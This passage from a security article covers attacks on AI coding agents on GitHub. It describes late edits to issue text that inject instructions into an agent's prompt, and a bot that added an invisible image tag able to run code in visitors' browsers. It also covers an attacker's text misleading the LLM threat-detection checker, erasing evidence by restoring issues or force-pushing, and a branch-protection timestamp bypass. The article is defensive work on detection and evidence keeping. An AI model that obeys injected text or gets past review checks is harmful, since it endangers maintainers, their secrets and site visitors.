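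Allowed sites can still supply harmful content. Projects that use Agentic Workflows can allow PyPI and npm, package registries where anyone can publish. If an attacker releases a new version of a package there after the maintainer's review, the agent can install it. The agent can also leak information through GitHub itself, as happened in the Comment and Control attacks. A firewall around the agent would not have stopped the theft in the 2025 Copilot attack, because a separate workflow job sent out the secrets.

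### Review of the resulting change

GitHub requires a person to review and merge Copilot's pull requests, and the person who asked for the work can't approve the result. In projects that require approvals, someone else therefore has to review the change before it is merged.

Microsoft found a case in which this kind of review was the main remaining protection. An issue in a copy of a documentation project asked for "diagnostic telemetry", and an AI bot responded by adding an invisible image tag that could run code in visitors' browsers. The bot could only propose the change, so a maintainer or another automated process would have had to merge it before it could harm visitors. Microsoft does not describe a late edit, but an attacker could use one to make the same request.

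Agentic Workflows also has a second LLM agent check the proposed changes before the write jobs start. If this agent finds leaked secrets or malicious code, the run stops. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the check uses the workflow's context to distinguish legitimate actions from threats. After a late edit, that context includes the attacker's text, so an unwanted but plausible change may look as if the maintainer requested it. Giving the checking agent the approved snapshot would probably help, because it could then detect that the maintainer had not approved that request.

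A human reviewer who opens the restored issue can make that comparison, but can't undo anything the agent or a workflow did before the review.

### Records of what the agent received

After a late edit, an attacker can restore an issue's text or force a branch back to the commit the maintainer reviewed. Proulx notes that the attacker can often restore the branch before GitHub's review page refreshes. GitHub also destroys Copilot's working environment after each session, so an investigator can't inspect it.

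The best evidence of a late edit is a copy of what the agent received. Agentic Workflows saves the prompt, the proposed code changes and a log of network requests with each run. If the saved prompt differs from the approved snapshot, the agent received unapproved text, even if the issue page looks normal. Without a snapshot, an investigator can compare the prompt with the restored issue.

The saved prompt may not include text the agent fetched later. GitHub logs the agent's tool calls, but the log doesn't necessarily include the text they returned. A network log can identify the site the agent contacted without preserving the page.

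For code, the run should record the hash of the commit it downloaded, and the project should keep a copy of that commit. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an attacker who builds software from a malicious commit and then force-pushes to erase the commit from the branch's history. The hash would still identify the commit, but without the copy, investigators might be unable to retrieve it.

Copilot's commit messages link to its session logs, which describe the agent's work. The logs could show when Copilot first planned an extra task, although it is less clear whether they preserve the issue text exactly as Copilot received it.

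### Records of edits and pushes

An issue's edit history can show that someone changed the text around the time the agent read it. GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment* explains that a comment's author can delete the content of an old revision, but the editor's name and the time of the edit stay visible. adnanthekhan's account indicates that an issue's author can delete revisions too. If those names and times also stay visible, the history of the issue in the opening example would still show edits just after 10:21 and at 10:30, before and after the agent read it at 10:22. This would be suspicious, but an investigator would still need the deleted text.

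Webhook payloads can supply it. In GitHub's *New webhook event actions are now live* (2016), the company announced that payloads for edited issues, pull requests and comments would include a "changes" object. The documentation for a Java library, github-api's *Class GHEventPayload.CommentChanges*, indicates that for comments this object contains the previous text. If issues work the same way, the two edits in the example would produce these records:

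| Edit | Previous text in the payload | Current text in the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Just after 10:21 | The original request | The altered request |
| 10:30 | The altered request | The original request |

Restoring the issue would create a second copy of the harmful text. The attacker can't remove the webhook messages from the project's own server, but the project receives them only if it set up a webhook for edits before the attack.

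GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a page that links each push and force push to a user and lets people compare the code before and after. This can reveal that someone moved a branch and then moved it back. But a push to a contributor's fork is recorded in the fork's history, so a maintainer may find nothing in the main repository and may lose the evidence if the contributor deletes the fork.

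Audit logs are more useful for detecting changes to settings than edits to issues. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* describes the log as a record of actions by the organization's members, so it may not include an outsider's edit. GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* gives a much shorter retention period for Git events, such as pushes, than for other events. Microsoft documents how long Copilot's session logs are kept.

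| Record | How long GitHub keeps it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment edit history | Users can delete old wording, but the editor and time remain | Anyone with read access |
| Webhook deliveries, including payloads | 3 days | Repository administrators, organization owners or the app's owner, depending on the webhook |
| Copilot session logs | The life of the account | Administrators |
| Organization audit log | 180 days | Organization owners |
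| Git events in the enterprise audit log | 7 days | Enterprise owners |

The three-day limit in GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries* is short for an attack that may go unnoticed at first, so a project should copy payloads, prompts and commit hashes to storage that the agent can't change. Keeping these copies outside the repository also helps if an attacker has stolen credentials. In the campaign Help Net Security described, an attacker with stolen credentials deleted workflow runs and their logs.

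If someone edited the issue shortly before the approval event, none of these records shows which version the maintainer read. Only an approval tool that records what was on the maintainer's screen would show that.

### Branch protection switched off and on again

Proulx bypassed the check in SLSA's source-tool in June 2025, showing how a platform's own records can hide a temporary change. The tool, which Ecosyste.ms lists as a proof of concept for SLSA's standard on source code, creates signed evidence that controls such as branch protection were in force when code entered a branch.

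Let u be the time when GitHub said the protection had last changed, and p the time when a commit arrived. If the protection is on now and

u ≤ p,

it should also have been on when the commit arrived, because nobody has changed it since.

Suppose a malicious maintainer switches the protection off at t₁, pushes a commit at p, and then switches the protection back on at t₂. The correct value of u is t₂, which is later than p, so the check should fail. But GitHub left u at a value from before t₁, so the check passed.

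Proulx found the flaw with an AI agent built on Google's Gemini CLI, while trying to disprove some of the agent's findings. Proulx reported it to the head of SLSA's source-code work on 27 June 2025, and the report reached GitHub the next day. The tool's maintainer reproduced the problem on 1 July, and GitHub confirmed on 21 July that it had fixed the timestamp.

The attacker in this case already had permission to change the repository's settings, unlike the outsider who edits an issue. But both could restore the original state, so a later check would find nothing. A correct timestamp shows that the rules changed after the commit arrived, but it doesn't show who changed them or what they changed.

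A log of each change is better evidence. Elastic's published detection rule *GitHub Protected Branch Settings Changed* searches GitHub's audit log for changes to branch protection settings. It covers only that category of event, so projects that use GitHub's newer rulesets should check that their alerts also cover ruleset changes.

SLSA describes the same trick in its list of threats and recommends a separate review for changes to the controls. It also suggests moving rules from the repository to the organization so that repository administrators can't bypass them.
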